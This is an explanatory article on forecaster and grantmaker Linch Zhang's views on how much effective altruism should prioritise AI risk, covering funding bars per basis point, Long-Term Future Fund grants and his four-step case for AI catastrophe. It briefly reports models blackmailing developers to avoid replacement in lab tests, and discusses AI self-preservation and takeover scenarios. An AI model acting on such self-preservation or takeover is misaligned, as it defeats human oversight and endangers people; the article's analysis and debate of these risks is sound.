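# Linch Zhang's views on how much effective altruism should prioritize AI risk

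## Who is Linch Zhang, and what choice does effective altruism face over AI?

Linchuan Zhang, who writes online as Linch, is a researcher, forecaster and grantmaker in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money and time. Since 2020 he has publicly discussed how the movement should weigh the threats to humanity's future, and for several years he helped decide which projects a charitable fund would pay for. In *Surprising but Inevitable*, Zhang (2026) called AI "likely the biggest deal this century" and described it as dangerous. That doesn't settle the harder question of how much of its money and effort the movement should devote to AI.

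### From Google to grantmaking

Zhang studied economics and mathematics, interned in data science at Impossible Foods in the plant-based meat company's early days, and worked as a software engineer at Google. He described this background in June 2020 in *I'm Linch Zhang, an amateur COVID-19 forecaster and generalist EA. AMA* (Zhang, 2020), a post on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. He had started forecasting that March, and by the end of June he ranked 11th among more than 1,000 people on the Covid-19 questions at Metaculus, a website where volunteers estimate the probability of future events.

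In December 2020, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises funders in and around EA, introduced Zhang as a staff researcher on forecasting and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority now). His publications there include two pieces on how forecasting could help the long-term future and a comparison of cost studies of cultured meat.

In early 2022, Zhang began volunteering for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes grants for work on global catastrophic risks, especially from AI and pandemics. By the time of the fund's question-and-answer thread in September 2023, he was working there roughly full time, "at least temporarily", and his title at Rethink Priorities had become senior researcher on existential security, meaning protection against the worst risks to humanity's future. He launched his newsletter, The Linchpin, on 2 July 2025.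 Forethought's undated profile, *Linch Zhang*, lists him as a fund manager at the LTFF and a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

The second of those titles is now out of date. Caleb Parikh announced in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (August 2026) that he and the fund's other current managers were stepping back and that the fund would close.

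### Why AI competes with malaria nets

Effective altruists compare whole problems, such as AI risk, pandemics, farm animals and global poverty, to decide which should get the next dollar or hour of work. They call this cause prioritization. Donors face the choice at EA Funds, the LTFF's parent, which offers separate funds for global development, animal welfare and the long-term future, according to *EA Funds and CEA are merging*. Rethink Priorities spreads its research over a similar range, including animal welfare, global health and development, global catastrophic risks and AI, according to its *About us* page. Researchers face the choice too, since a year spent studying the cost of cultured meat can't also be spent on AI. Zhang has done some work on both.

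Effective altruists usually compare problems on scale (how much is at stake), tractability (how much of the problem extra effort would remove) and neglectedness (how few others are already working on it). This method is hard to apply because the evidence differs so much between causes. Researchers can run trials of malaria nets and count the deaths averted. The value of animal welfare work depends on a judgment about how much a hen's suffering matters compared with a person's. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of most of the future's value. The benefit of working on it is a small change in the probability of something that has never happened, and nobody can check afterwards whether a given grant produced that change.

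Small changes in probability can still matter a great deal. With about eight billion people alive, a project that lowers the chance of human extinction by one basis point, a hundredth of a percentage point, would save about 800,000 lives in expectation, before counting anyone not yet born. Longtermists also count future people. Since humanity could last for many thousands of generations, they think the people now alive are a tiny part of what extinction would destroy, and that even very small reductions in risk can outrank programs with proven benefits today. Many people reject the premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. They can still accept the 800,000 figure, provided the danger falls within the lifetimes of people now living and the project does lower the risk by a basis point.

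In the 2023 thread, Zhang said he held a form of cosmopolitanism that is fairly standard within EA. He thought that moral value probably does not depend on what a mind is made of, and that people tend to underrate beings that look different from themselves. He expected most of the moral value in the future to lie in minds very unlike his. But he distinguished between experiences and preferences. He thought the case for satisfying the preferences of beings who do not yet exist was fairly weak, while the case for making sure that nobody tortures them was very strong.

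Within EA's work on catastrophic risks, AI has become a higher priority relative to other risks. Parikh noted that the LTFF's remit was broadly longtermist but that in practice it had come to focus mostly on AI risk over the last few years. Since 2017 the fund had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. When EA Funds launched the LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, in August 2026, it said that for now it would support biosecurity and nuclear work only where those fields overlap with AI, because it saw fewer opportunities in those fields and had little expertise in them.

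The total funding available to these causes can grow. In the same announcement, EA Funds pointed out that Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, had raised its 2026 support for programs recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator that concentrates on global health, from $175 million to $1 billion. It also cited an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that fortunes made in AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to intended philanthropic spending. If that much money arrives, the main shortage will be of organisations able to use it well, and of founders and staff to run them. Causes would still compete for people after competition for money had eased, because a good founder can build only one organisation at a time.

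### Toby Ord's estimates

Anyone who wants to rank threats to humanity needs some idea of how likely each one is. In EA the standard starting point is *The Precipice* (2020), a book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, and Zhang reasons from it too: when he asked other effective altruists in 2021 how much a basis point of existential risk was worth, he set the window at 100 years to match Ord's. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction qualifies, and so does a collapse or a dystopia from which humanity could never recover. His figures for the next 100 years include these:

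| Source of risk | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| All sources together | about 1 in 6 |
| Unaligned AI | about 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | about 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | about 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks, such as nanotechnology | about 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | about 1 in 10,000 |
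| Asteroid or comet impact | about 1 in 1,000,000 |

"Unaligned" here means roughly that the AI system's goals differ from those its makers or users intended. On these numbers, AI is 100 times as dangerous as climate change and 100,000 times as dangerous as asteroids, and it makes up more than half of the total risk.

These figures are one person's judgments. Nobody can measure how often an event happens if it would have ended the historical record, and Ord warned readers not to take the figures as completely objective or precise. He wrote that they should show the right order of magnitude, but that each could easily be three times too high or too low. Errors of that size would still leave AI ranked above climate change. If the risk from AI were 1 in 30 and the risk from climate change were 3 in 1,000, AI would be about 11 times as risky.

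Michael Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, found the factor of three surprisingly narrow and suggested, half in jest, that the true figures might be 10 to 50 times higher or lower. If the estimate for AI were 50 times too high and the one for climate change 50 times too low, the risk from AI would be 1 in 500 and the risk from climate change 1 in 20, reversing their ranking. Aird, who soon afterwards became Zhang's colleague at Rethink Priorities, also pointed out that the largest estimates have more room to be too high than too low. A risk stated as 1 in 10 could really be 100 times lower, but it can't be 100 times higher because a probability can't exceed 1.

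Aird also worried about what the AI figure covers. Ord wrote mostly about a system that pursues its own goals and seizes control of the future, but Aird could think of several other routes to disaster. A system might try to follow its instructions and make a catastrophic mistake, or it might obey a malicious operator. It might give people what they believe they value rather than what they would want on reflection. It might upset the balance between nuclear powers without pursuing any goal of its own. If Ord's 1 in 10 leaves some of these out, his estimate of the total risk from AI would be higher, and people who quote "1 in 10" may be talking about different risks.

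Some critics also think the figure is far too high. *Critical review of The Precipice*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that AI and engineered pandemics, which make up most of Ord's total, are both far less dangerous than he contends. Some of the imprecision comes from people repeating the numbers. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, a podcast page from 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation in the movement, gave the total as a 1 in 6 chance of humanity "being extinguished this century", which leaves out the collapses and dystopias that Ord had included.

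Even a perfectly accurate table would not be enough to decide how to divide a budget. As Aird noted, Ord's figures mainly concern scale. They provide little information about tractability, neglectedness, or how many good projects are waiting for funds. If one risk is 100 times as large as another, the next dollar spent on it is not necessarily 100 times as useful. Suppose a million dollars could remove either one part in a thousand of a 1 in 1,000 risk or one part in a million of a 1 in 10 risk. Spending it on the smaller risk would remove ten times as much risk.

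### How much weight Zhang's statements bear

Zhang's views on this are scattered across six years of posts, comment threads, fund documents and newsletter essays, some of which he wrote more carefully than others.

His forecasting record is some reason to take his probabilities seriously. He has said that 17% and 20% feel very different to him, a distinction he thinks most people do not feel. But his ranking came from Covid-19 questions that resolved within months, which does not show that he can forecast accurately over a century. When a reader of the 2020 thread asked whether anyone can forecast on the timescales relevant to existential risk, Zhang put off a full answer. He later agreed that the problem was hard but said he was optimistic such forecasting could be useful. He was similarly cautious in his research at Rethink Priorities, where he argued that forecasts over weeks to about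 three years can help reduce existential risk even if nobody gets better at predicting decades ahead.

Zhang's most considered piece on AI for a general audience is a February 2026 essay, *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps*. In it, Zhang (2026) called the essay "Plausibly the most important thing I've ever written on Substack". It is the best place to find his argument, but it is a poor guide to how sure he is of it. In a comment under the LessWrong version, *The simplest case for AI catastrophe*, he explained that he had deliberately dropped many of his usual signs of uncertainty because he thought the essay would be more pleasant to read without them.

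Zhang's forum comments are looser, and he revises them publicly. In one comment gathered in *All of Linch's Comments + Replies*, he wrote that recent versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, would more often than not find the same conceptual mistake in an article that he had found. He then added a correction, saying that he had been giving the model hints and that it usually failed without them. He also posted a draft of his four steps for criticism before the essay appeared. In the draft, he wrote that people have "little ability to know or control" what goal-seeking AI systems will do. One commenter objected that the commercial pressure to build such systems would fade if nobody could control them. Zhang replaced that wording in the published essay, writing that people "cannot specify" what the systems will want "or verify" what they will do. In November 2025, he wrote a post a day at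 a writing residency and published them on a separate blog to keep what he called "lower-quality ramblings" off The Linchpin.

Statements Zhang made for the LTFF need to be read differently, because they were made on behalf of several people and a fund usually wants donations. The 2023 thread opened with the claim that it could be an unusually good time to give, and Zhang joked there about shilling. He was careful to say when he was speaking only for himself, describing one answer as his own professional view and "absolutely not speaking for anybody else or the fund". The managers also disagreed in public. When a critic suggested that donors should perhaps look elsewhere if the fund could not reply to applicants on time, Zhang called that "very fair", and Parikh replied that it was not.

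Zhang also said things that probably didn't help the LTFF's fundraising. At one point, Open Philanthropy was adding about two dollars for every dollar the public gave to the fund, and a donor on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, thought the offer was too good to miss. Zhang replied that the match was real but might multiply a gift's impact by much less than three, because the extra money came from Open Philanthropy's longtermist budget and would probably have gone to similar projects anyway.

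## How much should be spent on existential risk, and on which risks?

In November 2021, Zhang asked readers of the EA Forum how many dollars the movement should be willing to spend to reduce existential risk by one basis point. He wanted the answer to help groups like Rethink Priorities choose what to study, since they could drop any risk that no realistic project would reduce at that price. He told readers to assume a funder like Open Philanthropy, which shared the movement's aims and wasn't short of money. The answer would be a funding bar, which is the most a funder will pay for a given benefit from the next grant.

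### Zhang's price for a basis point

The usual definition of existential risk includes a catastrophe short of extinction only if it would "drastically" curtail humanity's potential. Zhang found that word too vague, so for his question he counted a catastrophe as existential if it would permanently hold the value of the future below 50% of what Earth-originating intelligent life could otherwise achieve. This includes extinction, which leaves 0%, and a future of the worst possible suffering, which he scored at −100%.

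He had first suggested a cut-off of 90%. One commenter thought that even 50% was awkward, because the future could easily turn out less than half as good as possible without any catastrophe. They proposed putting a price on preventing a simpler risk, such as an asteroid that has a 0.01% chance of killing everyone and that only one funder has noticed.

Zhang gave his own answer in tiers. The last column divides each price by 800,000, the expected number of deaths among people now alive from one basis point of extinction risk.

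| Cost per basis point | Zhang's position, November 2021 | Cost per present life |
|---|---|---|
| About $100 million | Fund it, if the estimate is resilient | $125 |
| About $300 million | Lean toward funding if time-sensitive, otherwise do more research first | $375 |
| About $1 billion | Lean weakly against funding now, but pay for research and seed funding | $1,250 |
| Far above $10 billion | Don't fund, and lean weakly against deep research | Far above $12,500 |

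He wanted research on the $1 billion projects partly because the movement might have more money later. Governments and billionaires outside EA might also take up a project if the case for it was simple enough. He allowed exceptions in the top tier too. He thought a guaranteed plan to solve AI risk for $100 trillion would be worth researching, although EA could never pay for it. That plan would cost $100 billion per basis point on Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI.

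Zhang worked backwards to the $100 million figure from a project, which he declined to name, that people in the movement had gone from rejecting to favouring within a few years without learning much new about it. This gave him a rough idea of the price funders would now accept. He then raised that price twice, once because he suspected he was too optimistic about how much risk the project would remove, and once because he expected the movement to receive more money than the price implied.

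A friend of his instead divided all the money in EA by the total remaining risk, then adjusted for the next project being less productive than the average one. The friend's answer was similar but slightly lower. Dividing $50 billion, a figure that commenters used for EA's total funds, by Ord's overall risk of 1 in 6 gives $30 million per basis point before the adjustment.

Zhang set these tiers about seven weeks before he began making grants, going by the start date he gave in *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* (2022).

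In September 2022 Zhang added a warning that the figures were off-the-cuff and "very not robust". He still thought people short of time could reasonably rely on them, since others had independently reached similar numbers. But he worried about information cascades, in which many people repeat one person's guess until it looks like a consensus. He had some reason to worry, as the forecaster Nuño Sempere, reviewing such prices in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, mentions a private document in which Thomas Kwa priced "everything in EA" by working back from Zhang's estimate. By the time of the warning, Zhang saw more reasons to raise the price than to lower it. He also thought overspending on borderline projects did more harm than underspending, which was a reason for caution.

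### What the price can and can't settle

Ord's estimate of the existential risk from asteroids, 1 in 1,000,000, is a hundredth of a basis point. At $100 million per basis point, removing all of that risk is worth $1 million. His estimate for climate change, 1 in 1,000, is ten basis points, so removing all of it is worth $1 billion. Zhang argued that if every realistic project against one of these risks costs far more than removing the whole risk is worth, longtermists shouldn't prioritise such projects for their direct effect on existential risk. He allowed that the work could still be worthwhile if it helps people living now or is useful indirectly.

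Work on small risks can still be worth funding at that price. Zhang gave the example of a $100,000 project that would remove a tenth of the asteroid risk, which works out to $100 million per basis point. He called it a pretty good deal if somebody outside EA could run it with little oversight and it had negligible downsides.

Funders would use Zhang's bar of $100 million per basis point to decide whether to make the next grant, so the right total for AI depends on how many projects meet the bar. If only three AI projects could each remove a basis point for $50 million, a funder using the bar would spend $150 million on AI and stop, however large the remaining risk. Multiplying the bar by Ord's figure for AI, 1,000 basis points, gives $100 billion, which was twice what commenters thought the whole movement had. That figure shouldn't be read as a budget for AI. Costs also rise as funders use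 up the best opportunities, so the last basis points of AI risk might cost thousands of times as much as the first.

Zhang's statement that he would fund a one-basis-point reduction in existential risk at $100 million doesn't show that any project could achieve it at that price. There might be no such project, or there might be dozens at a tenth of the cost.

Participants in the thread put the cost of saving a life through the best global health charities at roughly $5,000. If every existential catastrophe meant extinction, existential risk work would save the lives of people now alive at a lower cost than malaria nets whenever reducing the risk by a basis point cost less than about $4 billion. But under Zhang's definition, some existential catastrophes would kill nobody.

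### Why other people's answers differed so much

The replies ran from about $25 million to more than $70 billion per basis point, mostly because people were answering different questions.

One respondent, Khorton, valued a basis point at $3.5 billion by multiplying 0.01% of seven billion people by $5,000 a life. Sempere counted future years as well. If a steady population of N people is worth $X per person per year, and each year counts for a fraction d (the discount rate) less than the one before, then the whole future is worth N × X / d, and a basis point is worth one ten-thousandth of that. With seven billion people, $5,000 and a discount rate of 5%, a basis point is worth $70 billion. With ten billion people, $10,000 and a rate of 0.01%, it is worth $100 trillion, and almost all of the difference comes from the discount rate.

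Others asked what the movement's money could buy. One respondent started at $50 million, but lowered the figure to about $25 million of well-directed funding after deciding that a single basis point clearly wouldn't be worth taking $100 million away from longtermist organisations. The LTFF had spent less than $6 million in its entire history to that point, so $100 million could have paid for a great deal. Zhang shared some of this intuition. He said he felt much better about taking the money from Open Philanthropy's reserves than from existing organisations, which was "probably indicative of something".

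Another respondent reasoned that if losing $2 billion of EA's $50 billion would raise existential risk from 10% to 10.13%, then each basis point costs about $154 million. A third had a gut feeling of around $1 billion per basis point, reasoning that the movement had plenty of money and little hope of scaling up its best projects without making them less effective.

Sempere later concluded that people, himself included, had valued longtermist projects too highly because they confused value with price. He illustrated the difference with headphones. A good pair was worth at least $6,000 to him in productivity and mental health, but he wouldn't pay that when excellent ones cost less than $500. A donor choosing between malaria nets and existential risk needs to know how much each does per dollar, but one who has already chosen existential risk should look for the cheapest basis point of risk reduction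 available, whatever that is worth.

On that approach, Sempere suggested that funders should eagerly accept anything near $5.4 million per basis point and reject anything above roughly $3 billion. His median estimate for technical AI safety research was about $27 million, well within Zhang's bar. But the plausible range was $1.8 million to $1.25 billion, and he wasn't sure that the AI safety community had done more good than harm, since people close to it had helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

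### The $20 billion puzzle and risks other than AI

Zhang was puzzled by an 80,000 Hours interview in which Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy mentioned a value of $200 trillion for saving the world. That implies $20 billion per basis point, or $25,000 per present life. This was 200 times Zhang's top price, and it didn't seem to him to match how Open Philanthropy spent its money.

Other participants explained that Cotra was describing research to speed up the response to new pathogens. Open Philanthropy had studied it because it looked robust and could absorb a lot of money. It regarded the estimate as a conservative lower bound and thought work on AI risk was more cost-effective. One participant argued that even the lower bound made longtermist work far more cost-effective than GiveWell's charities. The same person then saw the $25,000 figure, which is about five times the cost of saving a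 life with malaria nets, and accepted that the claim holds only for people who already care a lot about the long-term future.

The explanation didn't fully satisfy Zhang. He thought the longtermist projects that narrowly missed out on funding were much better value than $20 billion per basis point, and he found this easier to see outside AI, because "AI risk is very confusing". He suggested that grantmakers might be about 100 times more pessimistic than he was about reducing other risks. He had also sometimes heard, though almost never from grantmakers, that people don't really see existential risks outside AI as a concern. If that was the real reason, he considered it a communications failure among longtermists and a sign that the movement was allocating its people inefficiently. In 2021, he was defending work on other risks against people who gave AI nearly all the weight.

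### Rethink Priorities' comparison with nets and hens

In 2023, Rethink Priorities' Worldview Investigations Team tested whether existential risk work is still cost-effective for someone who doesn't care about the distant future. The team counted only people living over the next 120 to 180 years. It modelled 12 hypothetical projects costing $100 million each, varying the chance that a project has any effect, the chance that the effect is good, and the amount of risk removed or added.

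The team found that a project is more than ten times as cost-effective as malaria nets if it removes more than about 1.5 basis points of existential risk per $1 billion, which means it costs less than roughly $670 million per basis point. The table gives some of the results in years of healthy life, with animals' years converted into human equivalents.

| Use of the money | Healthy years gained per $1,000 |
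|---|---|
| Cage-free campaigns for hens, high moral weights | 1,132 |
| Risk project removing 7.2 basis points per $1 billion | 844 |
| Risk project removing 1.5 basis points per $1 billion | 200 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens, low moral weights | 73 |
| Malaria nets | 19 |

Zhang's top tier of $100 million per basis point equals ten basis points per $1 billion. Only three projects in the model achieved that much, and the team called all three implausible. Either very few projects meet Zhang's top tier or he was more optimistic than the team about how much a given amount of money can achieve. A project in his $300 million tier would still be more than ten times as cost-effective as malaria nets.

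Existential risk work compares less favorably with cage-free campaigns for hens than with malaria nets. If a hen's capacity for welfare is around 0.29 of a human's, the average in the estimates based on Rethink Priorities' own research, then cage-free campaigns do better than every risk project the team considered plausible. If it is only 0.01 to 0.04, most of those projects do better than the campaigns, though several do so by less than a factor of ten, which the team considered too small a margin to be meaningful. Someone who also values the distant future would get a much higher figure for existential risk work. So the case for putting this work above animal welfare depends on longtermism or on a low estimate of hens' capacity for welfare, while the case for putting it above malaria nets does not.

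### How the Long-Term Future Fund set its bar

The LTFF's grants were far too small for anyone to estimate their effects on existential risk in basis points. *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2023) puts the 2022 total at about $10 million across some 250 grants, an average of $40,000. To meet the bar of $100 million per basis point, a grant of that size would have to lower existential risk by 1 in 25 million. Asked in 2021 whether his bar applied to $100,000 grants, Zhang said it did, but that he had no idea how anyone could robustly estimate such a tiny effect. The time spent finding and evaluating the project would also be a large part of its cost.

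In the 2023 session, Zhang wrote that good consequentialists would have detailed estimates of what each grant and each grantmaker achieves, but "we aren't very competent." Instead, two or three managers typically rated each application, and the bar for funding depended on the money available. By Zhang's account, the fund tried to match Open Philanthropy's bar in 2021 and 2022. Then money ran short. In its April 2023 grant recommendations, the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) described putting roughly the bottom 40% of the grants above its bar on hold. Zhang thought that by the summer the fund's marginal grants were noticeably better than Open Philanthropy's, because it was turning down so much more. He expected the two bars to match again by about October if fundraising went well.

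In August 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) published *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, which used invented but representative grants to show donors the fund's threshold for making grants. Daniel Eth, another fund manager, credited the post to Zhang, though it uses "we" to refer to the fund. The fund warned that donors often imagine their money paying for a charity's average or best work, when they should ask what an additional dollar would buy.

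One example was a recent graduate of a top university who wanted 6 to 12 months' pay for an AI safety project that excited a mentor but not the fund's managers. Eth thought this was well below the bar during the shortage, but only a little below what longtermists would fund in normal times. The main hope for such a grant was that the applicant would turn out to be surprisingly good at research. *The Grant Decision Boundary*, a later list, included among its borderline cases a six-month stipend for independent AI safety research on detecting deception.

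Zhang wrote *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023) in his professional capacity, though he was speaking for himself. He saw advantages in having more funders, including competition on speed and access to different networks. But he warned that when a fairly well-known project has no funding, other grantmakers may have turned it down for a good reason. A donor who funds whatever is left over could therefore end up with the worst projects, even if existential risk is an excellent cause on average.

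### AI's share of the grants

The first substantial grant that Zhang investigated was for forecasting, not AI safety. It gave the founders of Manifold Markets $200,000 in early 2022 to build a public forecasting site that uses play money. He felt shaky about the grant at the time and very good about it later. That June the fund gave $316,000 to SERI MATS, a program that pairs new AI alignment researchers with mentors.

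By September 2023, the balance had shifted heavily toward AI. One manager said in the question session that nobody had objected to a recent decision to reserve almost all of the fund's limited money for alignment grants. Zhang, speaking for himself, wanted the next chair to understand alignment deeply, and ranked this above expertise in biosecurity, nuclear security or forecasting because the fund made more grants in alignment than in any other technical field.

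The managers still disagreed about how strongly to favour AI. Eth thought that the fund had supported too much biosecurity work and too little AI work. Parikh replied that most of the biosecurity grants dated from before the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, when EA had much more money, and that the fund should still support outstanding biosecurity projects. Zhang said that he tended to be more uncertain than his colleagues about the relative value of different kinds of work, so he saw smaller differences between them. He added that he might not have adjusted enough to the shortage of money. He didn't say what share AI should get, but his view was more compatible than Eth's with funding work on other risks.

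*A Qualitative Case for LTFF* (3 December 2024) is Zhang's fullest argument for the fund. In it, he called technical AI safety arguably one of EA's most important areas and said that, surprisingly, no other funder specialised in the part of it aimed at global catastrophes. He also wanted somebody to pay for researchers outside the AI companies, who would be freer to criticise them. He said most other large funders had real or apparent conflicts of interest, such as investments in those companies.

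He thought the fund needed well over $1 million a year. A million dollars would buy about ten years of work, enough for perhaps five to ten people in training and two to five independent researchers. In the same post, he acknowledged that it could buy 200,000 to 250,000 bednets instead. Spent on global health at $5,000 a life, $1 million saves about 200 people, while at his 2021 bar it would save 8,000 in expectation. Zhang didn't make this comparison, and he said a complete case for the fund would need a cost-effectiveness analysis.

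His argument depended on nobody else doing the same work at scale, and he said he would welcome replacements. By August 2026, other grantmakers had set up high-volume programs in technical AI safety, policy and career changes, Parikh wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. The LTFF had about $3.7 million left. It set aside roughly $2.8 million for existing applications and longtermist projects, and gave the other $0.9 million to its AI-focused successor.

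## How likely, and how soon, does he think an AI catastrophe is?

In his February 2026 essay, Zhang argued in four steps that AI is dangerous. Companies are building AI that will surpass people at almost every task that matters economically or militarily. Much of that AI will pursue goals in the world. Its makers can shape those goals but can't specify them or verify what the AI will do. He concluded that this "can all end very badly".

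In a forum post introducing the essay, Zhang (2026) complained that earlier introductions to AI risk overcomplicated the argument, relied on jargon or sounded like science fiction. He wanted to answer objections so subtly that readers wouldn't notice, but admitted that he had managed this for only a few of the common ones. The essay therefore leaves some serious objections unanswered.

### AI that surpasses people

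Zhang's evidence for the first step begins with the companies' plans. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta AI have said they want to build human-level or superhuman AI, and they plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars or more on it. He thought they would probably succeed if nobody stopped them. In February 2026 he rated AI as better than the best humans at chess, Go, StarCraft and weather forecasting, about level with skilled professionals at coding, competition mathematics and city driving, and slightly below people at most other tasks, especially physical ones. Parts of that list soon went out of date, and in a forum comment later that year he mentioned in passing that AI had "conquered math and cybersecurity".

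He also argued that nearly all forecasters had badly underestimated the speed of AI progress. In 1997 experts expected it would take 100 years for a computer to beat the best Go players, but it took about 20. In 2022, he wrote, the median AI researcher in surveys didn't expect AI to write simple Python functions until 2027.

A reader asked for the source of that last claim, since GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant released in October 2021, could already write simple Python functions. Zhang pointed to a graph in the write-up of a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, which also shows the 2022 answers. He had left the graph out because it was hard to read and would have taken too long to explain. The graph doesn't explain the discrepancy. Perhaps the median researcher in 2022 didn't know what existing tools could do, which would strengthen Zhang's example. Or perhaps the survey question described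 a harder task than "simple Python functions" suggests, in which case the forecast was more reasonable than it sounds.

Past underestimates don't guarantee that progress will continue. In a 2026 comment, Zhang noted that if growth that looks exponential eventually levels off, someone who always bets on the trend will be wrong exactly once, and someone who always bets against it will be right exactly once. The forum user titotal replied that people might see those who bet on the trend keep winning and conclude that it will never end. Zhang thought this mistake unlikely, though he agreed that people occasionally make it.

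### From chatbots to agents

Zhang gave three reasons to expect AIs that act as agents, rather than the very clever chatbot that many people who accept the first step still imagine. Companies already sell agents such as Claude Code, which can carry out a software project on its own, and in some laboratory tests models have blackmailed their developers to avoid being replaced. Models had also become much more goal-directed in only two years. Perhaps most important, companies and armies badly want agents. An AI that runs a whole factory, including the hiring and the logistics, is worth more than one that only gives superb advice on running it.

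He conceded in February that AI systems still planned poorly, often had time horizons of "several hours" and struggled to keep a plan coherent over days. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, reported that the abilities of public models that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart had shown the length of task that leading models could complete doubling every four months, and the update found some abilities still growing exponentially. If horizons doubled every four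 months, they would have grown nearly fivefold between February and November.

The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a measured horizon of 10 hours could really be between about 4 and 23 hours.

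Models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Zhang's second step requires agents that can plan well in the open world, where much of the work can't be checked automatically.

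The commenter who had objected to Zhang's draft because firms won't want agents they can't control added that even an agent that fails at mundane work more than 1% of the time may be unsellable. The commenter concluded that if companies ever learn to control AI well enough to deploy it widely, they will probably also have solved enough of the problem to prevent extinction. In a short reply in his collected comments, apparently to this objection, Zhang called it wrong "right now" and not worth going into in an introduction. He asked whether people outside AI commonly held that view.

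Zhang could have added that a company can learn from ordinary use that its agent files invoices correctly, but not how the agent would behave if it could overpower its owners, because that situation never comes up. An agent could therefore be reliable enough to sell and still be dangerous. The objection does show that Zhang can't take the incentives for granted. Companies want agents that do what customers ask, so they have a reason to pay for at least some of the control he thinks is missing.

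### Goals that nobody can specify or check

Zhang described modern AI as something companies grow and then shape, whereas programmers specify exactly what traditional software does in each condition. Companies first train a network on an enormous amount of text until it becomes extremely good at predicting the next word. This "base model" isn't yet useful. If someone asks it for help with taxes, it might reply with an insult, since people online often do. The company then puts the model through many situations and reinforces the responses it wants, such as polite answers and working code.

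Zhang accepted that this shaping works "up to a point", because a company will notice if its model openly defies users or embarrasses the company, and will train the behaviour away. But he gave two reasons to expect trouble later. Agents that pursue goals more strongly will probably try harder to preserve themselves and their goals. Agents will also meet situations unlike anything in their training as people use them for more of the world's work.

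This supports the claim that AI goals will differ somewhat from human ones, but it doesn't show by how much. Employers can't specify or verify what their employees want either, and they manage with contracts, supervision and the law. Those methods work because employees are not vastly more capable than everyone supervising them. Zhang's third step is therefore much more worrying if the first is true.

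Michael St Jules, another commenter on the draft, suggested that developers could make AIs averse to risk even if they couldn't give them the right goals. A risk-averse AI would prefer a modest, safe gain to a gamble on seizing everything. But developers would have to instil this caution through the same kind of training that Zhang distrusts, and they would have the same difficulty checking the result. Zhang does not appear to have replied.

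### How it could end badly

In the last step, Zhang described two ways that superhuman AIs with different goals might destroy humanity. They might attack first, because people could interfere with their plans or build a rival AI. Or they might kill people as a side effect, for instance by cooling the planet because data centres run better in the cold. Neither requires the AIs to be conscious or hate anyone.

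St Jules had three further objections. People maintain the hardware and infrastructure that AI depends on, and they can shut it down or destroy it. An AI that attacked humanity would therefore run a serious risk of being shut down or losing the people who keep it running. And killing everyone is hard, since humanity is resilient in many ways and governments and armies would respond to a threat of that size.

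Zhang also left these objections unanswered, although part of an answer follows from the essay's second step. If companies hand over factories, supply chains and robots to AI, AI will depend less on people for its upkeep, and switching it off will disrupt people's lives more. This would take time, since in February Zhang considered AI worse than people at most physical work, including folding laundry. So the objections are strong against a sudden takeover by something like today's systems, but weaker against one that follows years of growing reliance.

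Another forum user, in an exchange with Zhang, doubted that different values are the main danger. In the user's view, the danger depends on whether agents with different values have reasons to compromise peacefully or are pushed into conflict. People and states with opposed interests often trade rather than fight. Zhang thought that ordinary strategic logic led from different goals to disaster, but the same logic can favour a bargain when agents would lose a lot by fighting. He would need to show that AIs would soon be strong enough to gain little from bargaining with people.

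The same user was largely comfortable with humans losing control, and regarded the wish to keep humans in charge as a kind of speciesism. This matters for Zhang's view because he had said in 2023 that most of the future's moral value probably lies in minds very unlike his own. If AIs took over and created a great deal of value, the result might not count as an existential catastrophe under his 2021 definition, which depends on whether the future keeps at least half of its potential value. The essay doesn't argue against this possibility. Readers who mainly care about people now alive can set this question aside, because being killed would be bad for those people whatever the AIs did next.

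One reader praised Zhang for concluding only that AI "can" end badly. Zhang replied that moderation is relative, and that he thought the essay was more moderate than some introductions on LessWrong but more direct than those by Kelsey Piper or Daniel Eth. Elsewhere in the essay he made a stronger claim, writing that when you share the world with far more capable beings who want different things, the "default outcome" is that you don't get what you want. The four steps make a good case that disaster is possible, but to show that it is the default, Zhang would also have to show that safeguards usually fail and that AIs would win a conflict. He allowed that things might go well, since the companies' patchwork of safety measures might work, countries might agree to slow down or pause, or humanity might just get lucky.

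### The Hugging Face incident

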